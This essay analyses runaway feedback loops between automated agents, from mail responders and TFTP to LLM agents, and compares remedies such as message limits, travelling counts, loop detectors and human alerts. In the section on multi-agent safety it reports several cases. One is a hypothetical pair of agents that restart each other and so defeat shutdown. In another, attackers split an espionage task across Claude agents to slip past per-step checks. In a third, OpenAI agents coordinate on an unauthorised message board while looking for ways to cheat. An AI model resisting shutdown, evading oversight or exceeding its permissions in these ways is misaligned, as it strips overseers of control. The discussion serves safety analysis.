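In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some industrial systems are bound to have accidents because of two properties. Interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in ways operators don't expect or can't easily see. Tight coupling means that one event quickly leads to the next, with little room to intervene. A nuclear power plant has both properties, so a few small faults can combine into an accident before anyone understands what is happening.

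Perrow's account explains why a fast loop is dangerous, but many loops between agents don't fit it. The price loop on Amazon moved slowly, and an outsider could work out its rules. Two vacation responders replying to each other are a very simple system. His idea of complexity applies better if it includes connections that are simple but hidden, for example because each owner sees only one end.

Perrow also gives less support than his title suggests to the argument that no component is at fault. In the accidents he describes, several components usually fail, each in a minor way, but he argues that better components would not prevent every such accident.

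Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies safety, goes further in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) by separating safety from reliability. A component is reliable if it does what its specification requires. Safety is a property of the whole system, and a system can be unsafe even if every part is reliable. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Investigators thought the landing legs had probably produced a brief false signal as they unfolded. The software treated it as touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The signal was a normal effect of unfolding the legs, and the software followed its written requirements, which did not include ignoring it.

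Leveson treats accidents as failures of control. Someone has to work out which limits the whole system must respect, such as keeping the engines on until the craft has landed, and make sure that something enforces them. For vacation responders, the limit might be that no message from a person should cause more than a few automatic ones. The useful question is then what was supposed to enforce that limit, and in Ann and Ben's case nothing was.

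This approach works best when somebody is in charge of the whole system. NASA could have ordered a change to the lander's legs or software, but nobody has that authority over every mailbox on the internet, so enforcement there depends on people choosing to follow standards. Individual components can also still be partly at fault under this approach. A missing requirement for the lander's software is a fault in the document the programmers worked from, even if the code matched it exactly.

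### From a plain bug to a silent specification

Actual loops range from ordinary programming errors to cases where no published rule was broken.

A bug in a single program caused the ARMM loop. Richard Depew wrote ARMM in 1993 to cancel messages from anonymous-posting sites on Usenet, an early network of public discussion groups. According to the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, the part that recognised anonymous posts also reacted to ARMM's own control messages. On the night of 30 March, the program posted more than 200 messages to a group for Usenet administrators. Each message added text to the subject and other header lines of the one before, until a single header filled several screens. The messages crashed at least one mail system.

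Skirvin (1999), in *Cancel Messages*, blames a spelling error by Depew and says that the flood lasted several hours before it was turned off. The two accounts are compatible, since a misspelt pattern could have matched the wrong messages. Either way, the program did something its owner had not intended, and no second program contributed, so the first premise of the no-fault argument does not hold.

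The fault in the Trivial File Transfer Protocol (TFTP) was in its specification. TFTP sends a file in numbered blocks, and the sender waits for the receiver to acknowledge each block before sending the next. Originally, either side could resend its latest message whenever it received an old duplicate, to guard against lost messages.

Suppose the acknowledgement of block 10 is delayed. The sender treats the delay as a loss and sends block 10 again, and the receiver acknowledges it again. The sender then sends block 11 when the first acknowledgement arrives and again when the second arrives. The receiver acknowledges both copies, so the sender sends block 12 twice, and so on until the transfer ends or the network loses one of the duplicates. In a file of 1,000 blocks, one late acknowledgement could cause the sender to send the last 990 blocks twice.

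*Requirements for Internet Hosts* (Braden, 1989), a standard for computers connected to the internet, places this bug "in the protocol specification". According to the passage, reprinted in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Sorcerer's Apprentice Syndrome*, a completed transfer still delivers the correct file, but the extra traffic is dangerous. Congestion often causes the original delay, and sending everything twice worsens the congestion, which can delay more messages and even make the transfer time out.

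Both programs did what the protocol allowed, and the result was still bad. Blaming the shared rule still means finding a fault, but in the protocol document rather than in either program. Moore's mail standard treats storms in general this way, borrowing a definition of "sorcerer's apprentice mode" as a bug in a protocol.

Vacation responders seem to have had no clear rule to follow before Moore's standard appeared in August 2004. Careful programmers already limited their responders' replies, but a programmer whose responder answered every message was ignoring good practice rather than a published requirement. The specification was incomplete, whereas TFTP's rule was wrong.

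The cases compare as follows:

| Case | Did each program follow its specification? | What would end the loop | Cost of that change to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARMM | No | Correcting ARMM | None |
| TFTP before October 1989 | Yes | A new rule for the sender | Practically none |
| Vacation responders before August 2004 | Yes, as far as one existed | A limit in either responder | Practically none |
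| Three networks | Yes | One network giving up its preference | A route it would rather use |

The last column matters most for the argument that no single component is at fault. It is hard to call a component blameless if it could have prevented the loop by giving up almost nothing, even if its specification allowed what it did. Only the networks would have had to give up something valuable to prevent a loop.

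### When a rule creates a defect

The most direct objection to the no-fault argument is that a responder with no limit on its replies is defective by any reasonable standard, since one note to each sender is enough. A programmer can anticipate that some incoming mail will come from programs without foreseeing Ann's responder in particular. The same criticism applies to agent software that calls a model repeatedly with no effective limit on the number of rounds.

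This objection is sound, but it implies that both responders are defective, since either could have ended the loop. Blaming only one requires a further reason. If Ann's responder has a limit and Ben's doesn't, their exchange ends, and Ben may never learn that his is faulty, because the fault does no visible harm until his responder exchanges messages with another that has no limit.

A published rule can settle which side is at fault. Braden's standard forbids a TFTP sender to resend a block because of a duplicate acknowledgement. The receiver may still repeat its acknowledgements, which no longer do any harm. Before the rule, neither program was more to blame than the other, because the committee could have broken the loop at the receiver instead. After the rule, the sender was at fault if it resent blocks in this way.

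Braden's 1989 standard turned code that had been correct in 1988 into a bug, but the rule took a long time to reach every programmer. The TFTP specification itself was not corrected until May 1992, more than two and a half years later (IETF, 1992). In 2011, Garrod reported in *potential TFTP bug* that the widely used transfer program curl still seemed to have the fault. An Apache bug report describes the same behaviour in another TFTP program as a "direct violation" of the 1989 standard.

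Fault depends on more than whether the rule existed yet. The duplicates already wasted capacity in 1988, and engineers wrote the rule because they understood the harm. The rule changed how much anyone could expect of a programmer who had never seen the problem. The no-fault argument is therefore most persuasive after people start connecting a new kind of program and before they learn which precautions it needs. LLM agents with different owners are still in that period, since standards bodies have yet to agree on a rule against loops between them.

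### The person who connected the parts

Another objection is that the person who connected the components is at fault for not checking what they would do together. The objection is strong for a multi-agent framework in which one developer writes the instructions for both the drafting agent and the checking agent, because that developer can read both sets of instructions, run the agents together and set a limit on the whole exchange. Likewise, in Anthropic's experiment with three agents rewriting one backend, whoever assigned the incompatible jobs was responsible for the conflict, whatever the agents did afterwards.

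Moore applies a similar principle to mail. A responder that directs replies to another responder must prevent loops. This duty falls on the person who writes the program, who is best able to see the danger because they know it will connect two automatic systems.

On open networks, often nobody has made the connection deliberately. Ann connected the two responders by asking Ben about a meeting, and it would be absurd to blame her for the loop. None of the three networks agreed to form a ring either; it resulted from the separate agreements each had made with its neighbours.

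The owners may also be unable to see the whole path. Griffin and colleagues point out that networks don't widely share their routing policies and that the policies they do publish are often incomplete. Even full disclosure might not solve the problem, because deciding whether a set of rankings has a stable arrangement is NP-complete. No known method can do it quickly for every large network, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Small cases like the ring of three are still easy, so the difficulty of checking the whole internet doesn't excuse failing to check two agents.

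The path can also change without anyone editing a setting. Griffin and colleagues give an example in which four networks have exactly one stable arrangement. If a single link fails, the remaining connections form BAD GADGET, and the networks have none. The broken link is a faulty component in the ordinary sense, but links fail often, and repairing this one would only hide the conflict until the next failure.

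But preventing a loop doesn't always require a view of the whole path. In a 1993 message from the same collection as Kantor's, Al Varney of AT&T's network-equipment division explains that telephone exchanges can pass along a count of how often a call has been forwarded. An exchange can then stop a looping call without a record of where it has been. Many exchanges that can't pass on a count forward only one unanswered call at a time from any number by default, so a call that comes back to its starting point goes no further. However, a second caller may not get through while the first call is still ringing.

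Ignorance therefore excuses an owner for not predicting a particular loop, but it is a poor excuse for leaving out an easily added limit that works against any loop. It stops being an excuse once somebody reports the problem. If Ben hears that his responder has sent Ann 300 notes and leaves it on, he is responsible for the next 300, even though Ann's program is still part of the loop.

In the routing case, there is no easy limit to impose, and responsibility is harder to assign. The network operators can negotiate, but each has a reason to hope that another will give way.

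### Safe agents in unsafe groups

Anderson (2026) makes a broader version of the claim in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, and argues that safety often fails to carry over from single AI agents to groups. A group may lack a safety property that all its members have, or have a dangerous ability that none of them has alone.

One such property is corrigibility, which means that an agent lets people correct it or shut it down. Anderson cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that agents can be corrigible individually but not as a group. Suppose, for example, that two agents each stop when their owner tells them to, but also restart the other if it stops working. If the owner stops one, the other restarts it. Each agent obeys every command and would pass a test on its own, but the owner can't turn off the pair without stopping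 both at the same moment.

This extends the argument beyond runaway traffic. Connecting programs can make a mailbox unusable, but it can also cause the owner to lose control of the programs, which is more serious.

The real incidents that Anderson describes are less clear. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used Claude for an espionage campaign. The group had one agent divide the work into harmless-looking subtasks for other agents, so checks on each subtask missed the overall purpose. The attack didn't require a feedback loop, and the hackers were plainly responsible, but the case shows that checking each component separately can miss a harm that someone has spread across them.

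In the 2026 attack on the software platform Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents coordinated through a message board they had set up without permission. Some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were continuing. This comes close to a feedback loop, because each agent's participation gave the others a reason to continue. The agents also shared methods of attack, which may have let the group succeed where single agents would have failed.

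But Anderson acknowledges that an agent would probably have found the message board only if it was already looking for ways to cheat on its task, so the agents were somewhat faulty before they influenced each other. OpenAI had also deliberately switched off its monitoring for these tests and used models that refused fewer hacking requests. Interaction between the agents seems to have made existing faults worse, but this case doesn't show that harm can arise when no component is faulty. Investigations were still under way when Anderson wrote, and he calls his conclusions somewhat speculative.

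Anthropic's report on multi-agent systems describes a more controlled comparison. Groups of four agents discussed two options, for example in hiring or buying property, and then voted. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also had private facts that, combined across the group, pointed to the better one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option in about 85% of 400 episodes, and groups of other Claude models in only 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

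The agents could evidently judge the evidence once they had it, so a test of one agent's judgement would have predicted a much better result than the groups achieved. But to succeed, each agent also had to recognise that its private information mattered and argue for it against an apparent consensus. An agent that fails to do this has a weakness of its own, which shows only when it works with others.

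The same is true of Ben's responder, which seems good until it receives a note from Ann's. Testing components together would reveal such weaknesses, but Anderson found little such testing in the safety documents that AI companies publish with their models. Apart from some basic tests for Claude Opus 5, the only multi-agent evaluation he found was Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business in which agents compete. His foundation works on multi-agent safety and was recruiting researchers, so it has a stake in the subject. The gap still matters, because a company that tests each agent alone can't know whether a group of them will stop when told to.

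## What stops a loop, and where each remedy fails

Ben can end the loop with Ann's responder by switching his own off, but then nobody learns that he is away. Other remedies keep the program running but lower the gain (so that fewer messages draw a reply), cap the total number of messages, or break the path between the agents.

### Reasons not to answer

If every responder obeys a label such as mail's Auto-Submitted line, the gain for automatic messages falls from 1 to 0. Even an unreliable label helps. If half the notes between Ann's and Ben's responders lost their labels at random, the gain would be 0.5 and each chain would average two automatic messages. But labels often disappear for a fixed reason, such as a gateway stripping them from every message. The gain on that route stays at 1, and testing another route won't reveal the problem.

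Agents that would otherwise have to answer each other need permission to stay silent, and their software has to accept silence. OpenClaw's heartbeat, a timed check, provides both by giving the agent a fixed phrase to use when it has nothing to report. According to OpenClaw, the software looks for this phrase at the start or end of the reply and discards the whole reply if the rest is no longer than 300 characters. The extra length is presumably allowed because models tend to add a remark.

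This rule can also suppress a real message. If the agent writes that Ben would prefer Thursday and then adds the phrase unnecessarily, Ann never sees the message. Silent checks also use tokens, because the model has to run before it can report that nothing happened. With a history of 100,000 tokens, a silent check every half hour uses 4.8 million tokens a day. OpenClaw estimates that a check in a fresh session needs only 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, or at most 240,000 a day. If the checklist file exists but is empty, the software skips the check without calling the model.

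A heartbeat answers a timer rather than another agent. For exchanges between agents, OpenClaw's *Session Tools* describes a second fixed phrase, which the agent that received the original message can use to end the exchange early. Otherwise, the software stops the exchange after at most five turns. The cap is needed because an agent that considers every thank-you worth answering will never use the phrase. An agent can also stop replying too soon. Ann's agent can't tell a finished conversation from a lost message, so it may send a reminder and start the exchange again.

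Memory of earlier answers lowers the gain to 0 for exact repeats. It fails if a known sender uses a new address or rewords the same request. LLM agents can fail even when they have the full record. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports that agents often treated a repeated request for a finished step as a new order. The agents checked the prerequisites and repeated the step without asking whether anyone still needed it.

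Telling the agents that each step happens only once helped some models more than others. When DeepSeek V4 Pro could reason before answering, it succeeded in 16 of 32 runs without this instruction and in all 32 with it. When it couldn't, its successes rose only from 4 to 11. A program that keeps its own list of finished steps and blocks repeats doesn't depend on the model's judgement, but it will also block legitimate repeats, such as a customer's order for a second pizza.

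The record also has to be available in every conversation the agent holds. In the trial by Shapira and colleagues, Ash recognised an impostor using its owner's display name and refused their requests. The impostor then opened a private channel, where Ash had no access to the earlier exchange and accepted them as its owner.

### Limits, and what they count

A hard limit on turns, hops, time or money leaves the gain unchanged until the agents reach the limit, then cuts the gain to 0. The limit doesn't depend on what the agents write, so it works even when their judgement fails. But it can also cut off useful work. When the agents reach the limit, the program can pass the case to a person or, as Anthropic suggests, return the best attempt with caveats. If the program also saves its state, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends, the task can resume and a wrong stop only delays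 it.

A limit can also count the wrong thing. Suppose Ann's and Ben's scheduling agents may each take 20 turns per session, where a session is a conversation with its own history, but the software on both sides opens a new session for every incoming message. Ann's agent thanks Ben's, which uses one of its 20 turns to return the thanks. That reply opens a new session on Ann's side, and the exchange continues. After 1,000 messages there have been 1,000 sessions of one turn each, so neither agent reaches its limit. Each new session also starts without the history that could show the agent that it has already settled the meeting.

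If one of the agents sends a message every 30 seconds and each message costs 2 cents, other limits would work as follows:

| Limit | When it stops the exchange |
|---|---|
| 20 turns per session | Never |
| 20 automatic messages in a chain, with the count travelling in the message | After 10 minutes |
| 50 replies a day to the same address | After about 50 minutes |
| $5 a day for each agent | After a little over four hours |

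A count carried in the message stops a loop soonest, but both programs have to pass it on. If Ben's software drops the count, Ann's software starts again from zero at every reply. Ann can also use her own log to limit how many replies each address gets per day, which doesn't depend on Ben's software. But if the limit only delays the last reply until midnight, the loop resumes the next day.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses a travelling count in Lambda, a service that runs a piece of code, called a function, whenever an event arrives. A function might mistakenly put its result back into the queue that triggered it, which triggers it again. Lambda stops such a chain after about 16 runs, according to AWS's *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops*. AWS stores the count in a header that travels with the event between runs, so a fresh start of the function doesn't reset it.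 The safeguard is on by default, and AWS (2026) announced at the end of August that it now covers all commercial regions.

The count goes up only if the function uses a supported version of AWS's software development kit and sends the event to a supported service. A loop that passes through anything else can go undetected. The safeguard can also stop legitimate work. A function that fetches a long list page by page, requesting each new page through the same queue, would stop at around page 16, although it would have finished on its own.

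Counting rounds is a weak defence against storms, as Bernstein's example of the three forwarding accounts showed. A shared allowance would work better. Suppose the first message carries an allowance of 100, and each message uses one unit and divides the rest among the messages it triggers. The total number of messages can't exceed 100, however many each one triggers, as long as every program on the path divides the allowance correctly.

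### A self-reported case

A case from May 2026 resembles the session example, though the only evidence is the owner's account. *400 Million Tokens Burned Overnight*, by nerudek_vibecoder, describes a system of four agents in which one agent welcomed another that had just come online, then resent the welcome every 60 to 90 seconds. A bridge program forwarded each copy, and each copy opened a new session that loaded thousands of tokens of instructions. The owner reports 5,080 requests and about 400 million input tokens in roughly 15 hours. Every session stayed within its own limit, and no error appeared.

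The bill was only $22.97 because the system ran on a cheap model from DeepSeek. The owner estimates that running it on Claude Sonnet would have cost about $1,245.

The numbers don't quite agree. One welcome every 60 to 90 seconds makes 600 to 900 in 15 hours, so each welcome would have needed about six to eight requests. That is possible if the agent called tools in each session, but the post seems to count every request as another welcome. The token total probably also includes ordinary work, which uses about 100 million tokens on a heavy day.

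The repeated welcomes may not have been a feedback loop. The new agent had an unstable connection, and the first agent welcomed it each time it reappeared on the network. If the connection was failing for reasons unrelated to the welcomes, the first agent was responding to outside input. The post's diagram shows each response leading to the next reappearance, but the text doesn't explain how.

A count that travels with the message would have stopped Ann's and Ben's agents, but here it would have restarted from zero with every reappearance. A daily cap would have worked in both cases. A cap of 150 million tokens, for example, would have left room for a heavy day and stopped the system well before the 262 million it used on the first day. The owner instead made the bridge ignore duplicate welcomes for a while, allowed only one session per new agent, and set up live alerts on token use.

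### Slower replies and random delays

A longer delay between replies gives people time to act, though it leaves the gain unchanged. If a responder waits one minute before its first reply and doubles the wait each time, a steady loop produces 15 messages in a month, compared with 43,200 at one a minute. In a storm with a gain of 2, each generation has twice as many messages but takes twice as long, so the rate stays roughly constant, but with a gain of 3, traffic still grows. The same delays would also stretch a useful negotiation of ten messages to 17 hours.

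A rate limit slows only the fastest exchanges. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, sessions can send messages to each other. The software blocks further messages after a rapid burst. It also blocks any message that a session addresses to itself, which prevents the smallest possible loop.

A random delay helps when agents interfere with each other by acting at the same moment. The two copies of the calling feature in Zave's example kept colliding because they waited equally long. If each picked one of ten waiting times at random, they would collide on the next attempt with probability 1/10, and on all of the next three with probability 1/1,000. Random timing would also help a ring of four networks reach a stable arrangement. It can't help the ring of three, which has no stable arrangement, or two vacation responders, which don't collide.

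### The five-second pause in the Flash Crash

The best-documented effect of a short pause comes from the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Staff of the CFTC and SEC, which regulate US futures and securities markets, wrote the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Much of it concerns the E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large companies.

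That afternoon, a large investor used a program to sell 75,000 contracts. The program aimed to sell 9% of the number traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and resold them to each other. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 p.m., these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the investor's program sold faster.

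The 9% rule implies a threshold like a gain of 1. If the investor's contracts had been the only ones traded, and each had changed hands more than about eleven times within a minute, the investor would have sold more in the next minute. Other trades also counted towards the volume, so the real threshold was less clear-cut.

At 2:45:28, the price of the E-Mini fell 12.75 points in about half a second, according to CME Group, which runs the exchange. This triggered an automatic five-second halt in trading, during which traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. When trading resumed, the price was about 1,056.5, and it then rose by more than 40 points, or almost 4%. In slides presented later that month, SEC and CFTC (2010) staff also dated the start of the rebound to the halt.

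The timing is good evidence that the pause helped. The investor's program kept selling for several minutes afterwards, so the recovery didn't depend on the program stopping. But we can't tell from one event what would have happened without a pause, and the price had already fallen so far that buyers might have returned anyway. CME Group (2010) credits its pause with the recovery of the whole stock market that day, but it has an interest in that conclusion.

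The halt in E-Mini trading didn't protect individual shares. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels, and some shares sold for a penny.

Another pause, on 24 August 2015, brought no immediate recovery. The E-Mini fell to its limit of 5% below the previous close, and the exchange halted trading from 9:25 to 9:30 a.m. The SEC (2015) reports that SPY, a fund that follows the same index, opened down 5.2% and was down 7.8% by 9:35. If investors were selling because they had become more pessimistic, there may have been no loop for the pause to break.

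US exchanges now also pause trading in individual shares. If a share's quotes reach the edge of a permitted price range and don't recover within 15 seconds, a five-minute pause begins, according to the LULD Plan's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026).

The pause in 2010 gave new buyers time to arrive, but Ann's and Ben's responders have no equivalent. If a mail server held their messages for five minutes and then delivered them, the loop would resume where it had stopped. Discarding the messages instead would end the loop, because a steady loop has only one message in flight. To end a storm, the server would have to discard every outstanding message, and it might also discard mail that somebody needed.

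### One owner for a shared object

A heater and an air conditioner with incompatible settings will still counteract each other even if they run more slowly. A single thermostat that controls both would end the conflict by allowing only one target temperature.

*CoAgent* (2026) describes three ways that current systems keep LLM agents from interfering with each other: running one agent at a time, deciding in advance which parts each agent may change, and giving each agent a copy and merging the copies at the end. Only the second reliably prevents a revert loop. Agents that take turns can still undo each other's work, and separate copies postpone the conflict until the merge, when somebody has to choose between the versions.

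A lock reserves an object for one agent until it has finished. Like taking turns, it keeps two edits from colliding but doesn't make them compatible. If the agent holding the lock gets stuck, the others have to wait. *CoAgent* also points out that an agent may have to hold its locks for an entire task, which blocks every other agent that needs the same objects.

Sole ownership also prevents other agents from correcting the owner's mistakes. On Wikipedia, AnomieBOT kept restoring references that a faulty CyberBot II had damaged. If CyberBot II had owned those pages, there would have been no revert loop, but the damage would have stayed until a person noticed it.

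An arbiter avoids this by letting several agents make changes and settling any conflicts between those changes. It has to understand what each agent is meant to do, and every dispute has to wait for its decision. The editors behind MathBot and the link-fixing bots took two months to agree among themselves.

### Checking the work instead of the words

A limit on rounds counts useful and useless rounds alike. A detector is meant to tell them apart so that the program can stop the useless ones early.

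The simplest detectors look for repeated actions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests hashing every tool call together with its inputs, and reporting a loop when a hash repeats within a set number of steps. PraisonAI's *Loop Detection*, part of the manual for an agent framework, adds two more patterns, a pair of alternating calls and a check that keeps returning the same result.

An agent can escape the hash check by changing a single word. *The cognitive companion* (2026) similarly objects that the rules in widely used frameworks can't recognise repetition of meaning. In Nakatsu and Wang's sales experiment, comparing wording detected none of the 12 polite loops.

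Software can instead track the state of the work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests treating an agent as stuck when its state hasn't changed for a given number of steps. For Ann's and Ben's scheduling agents, the state could be the agreed time and the list of open questions. It changes when one agent proposes Tuesday and again when the other accepts, but no later message changes it. If the software allows three messages without a change, it stops the exchange after the fifth message, even if the agents word each thank-you differently.

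The hard part is deciding what to include in the state. If it includes traces of the loop itself, it changes every round. The researcher in Shapira and colleagues' study exploited this by having Ash write the time of each check into the file it was checking. A draft that alternates between two versions also changes every round, so the detector has to compare it with all earlier versions. The detector could also track a number that should fall, such as the number of objections the verifier still has open. For the customer who asked about the missing feature, that number stays at one throughout.

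Detectors also raise false alarms. An agent that checks a twenty-minute job every minute gets the same answer many times, although nothing is wrong. A programmer reorganising code may break thirty tests before repairing them. A return to an earlier version can be harmless too. Geiger and Halfaker estimated that at most 4% of the reverts between Wikipedia bots were real conflict, so an alarm at every revert would have been false at least 96% of the time.

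Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when loops are rare. Suppose 1% of runs contain a loop, and the detector catches 95% of those but flags 5% of the healthy runs. In 10,000 runs, it raises 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones. The first response to an alarm should therefore do little harm if the alarm is false. PraisonAI's software first warns the agent, and blocks it only if the repetition continues. A warning may prompt an LLM agent to try another approach, or just to reword the old one.

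*The cognitive companion* proposes monitoring the model's internal activity, which might reveal repetition that isn't apparent in the text. People who rent a model from a provider usually can't see that activity, so they have to rely on the text and the state of the work.

### Calling a person

Some loops need a person to make a decision that no agent has the authority to make, such as which spelling a wiki should use. A person can also see that a conversation has become pointless even if no rule covers it. The weakness of human intervention is that it takes time.

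In the case of the repeated welcomes, the owner checked the usage dashboard once a day. A problem that starts at a random time would then run for an average of 12 hours before the next check. At the reported rate of about 27 million tokens an hour, it would use about 320 million tokens. If an alert had gone out immediately and the owner had responded within 20 minutes, the loop would have used about 9 million.

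The person also needs a way to stop the agents. When the owner shut down the bridge program, the computer restarted it automatically, and the welcomes continued until the owner disabled the service. Slack's *Agent sessions* describes a stop button that appears while an agent is working in a thread. The button suits a long task better than a loop of four-second turns, where it might disappear before anyone could press it.

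People make mistakes too. In Shapira and colleagues' trial, an owner took down an agent over a loop that a user was keeping going. Such a mistake is easy to undo if the first step is to pause the agent and save its work.

The table compares the remedies against the four kinds of loop:

| Remedy | Reply loop | Storm | Revert loop | Task loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label for automatic messages | Works if the label survives and no reply is needed | Works under the same conditions | Little use, since the edit still looks wrong | Little use, since the agents must answer each other |
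| Permission to stay silent | Works if the agent judges well | Works if enough agents stay silent | Leaves the other agent's version in place | May leave the task unfinished |
| Memory of earlier answers | Works against exact repeats | Works, but many agents can still send many messages | Works if an agent stops after being undone | Misses reworded attempts |
| Limit on rounds | Works if new sessions don't reset it | Often too late | Keeps whichever version came last | Works, but needs a fallback |
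| Limit on total messages or money | Works, sometimes late | Works best | May miss a slow loop | Works, but may cut off useful work |
| Slower replies | Buys time | Buys time if delays grow as fast as traffic | Leaves the conflict in place | Slows useful work too |
| Random delay | No effect | No effect on the gain | Helps only if timing is the cause | Helps only if timing is the cause |
| Pause | Works if the software discards the waiting message | Works if it discards all of them | Helps if someone changes a target meanwhile | Helps if new information arrives |
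| One owner or arbiter | Rarely applies | Works if the owner can close a shared list | Works best | Works if one agent can accept the result |
| Check for progress | Works once nothing is left to settle | May be too slow | Finds repeated versions, with many false alarms | Works if progress is measurable |
| Person | Works if an alert arrives | Usually too late | Works well for disputes | Works well as a fallback |
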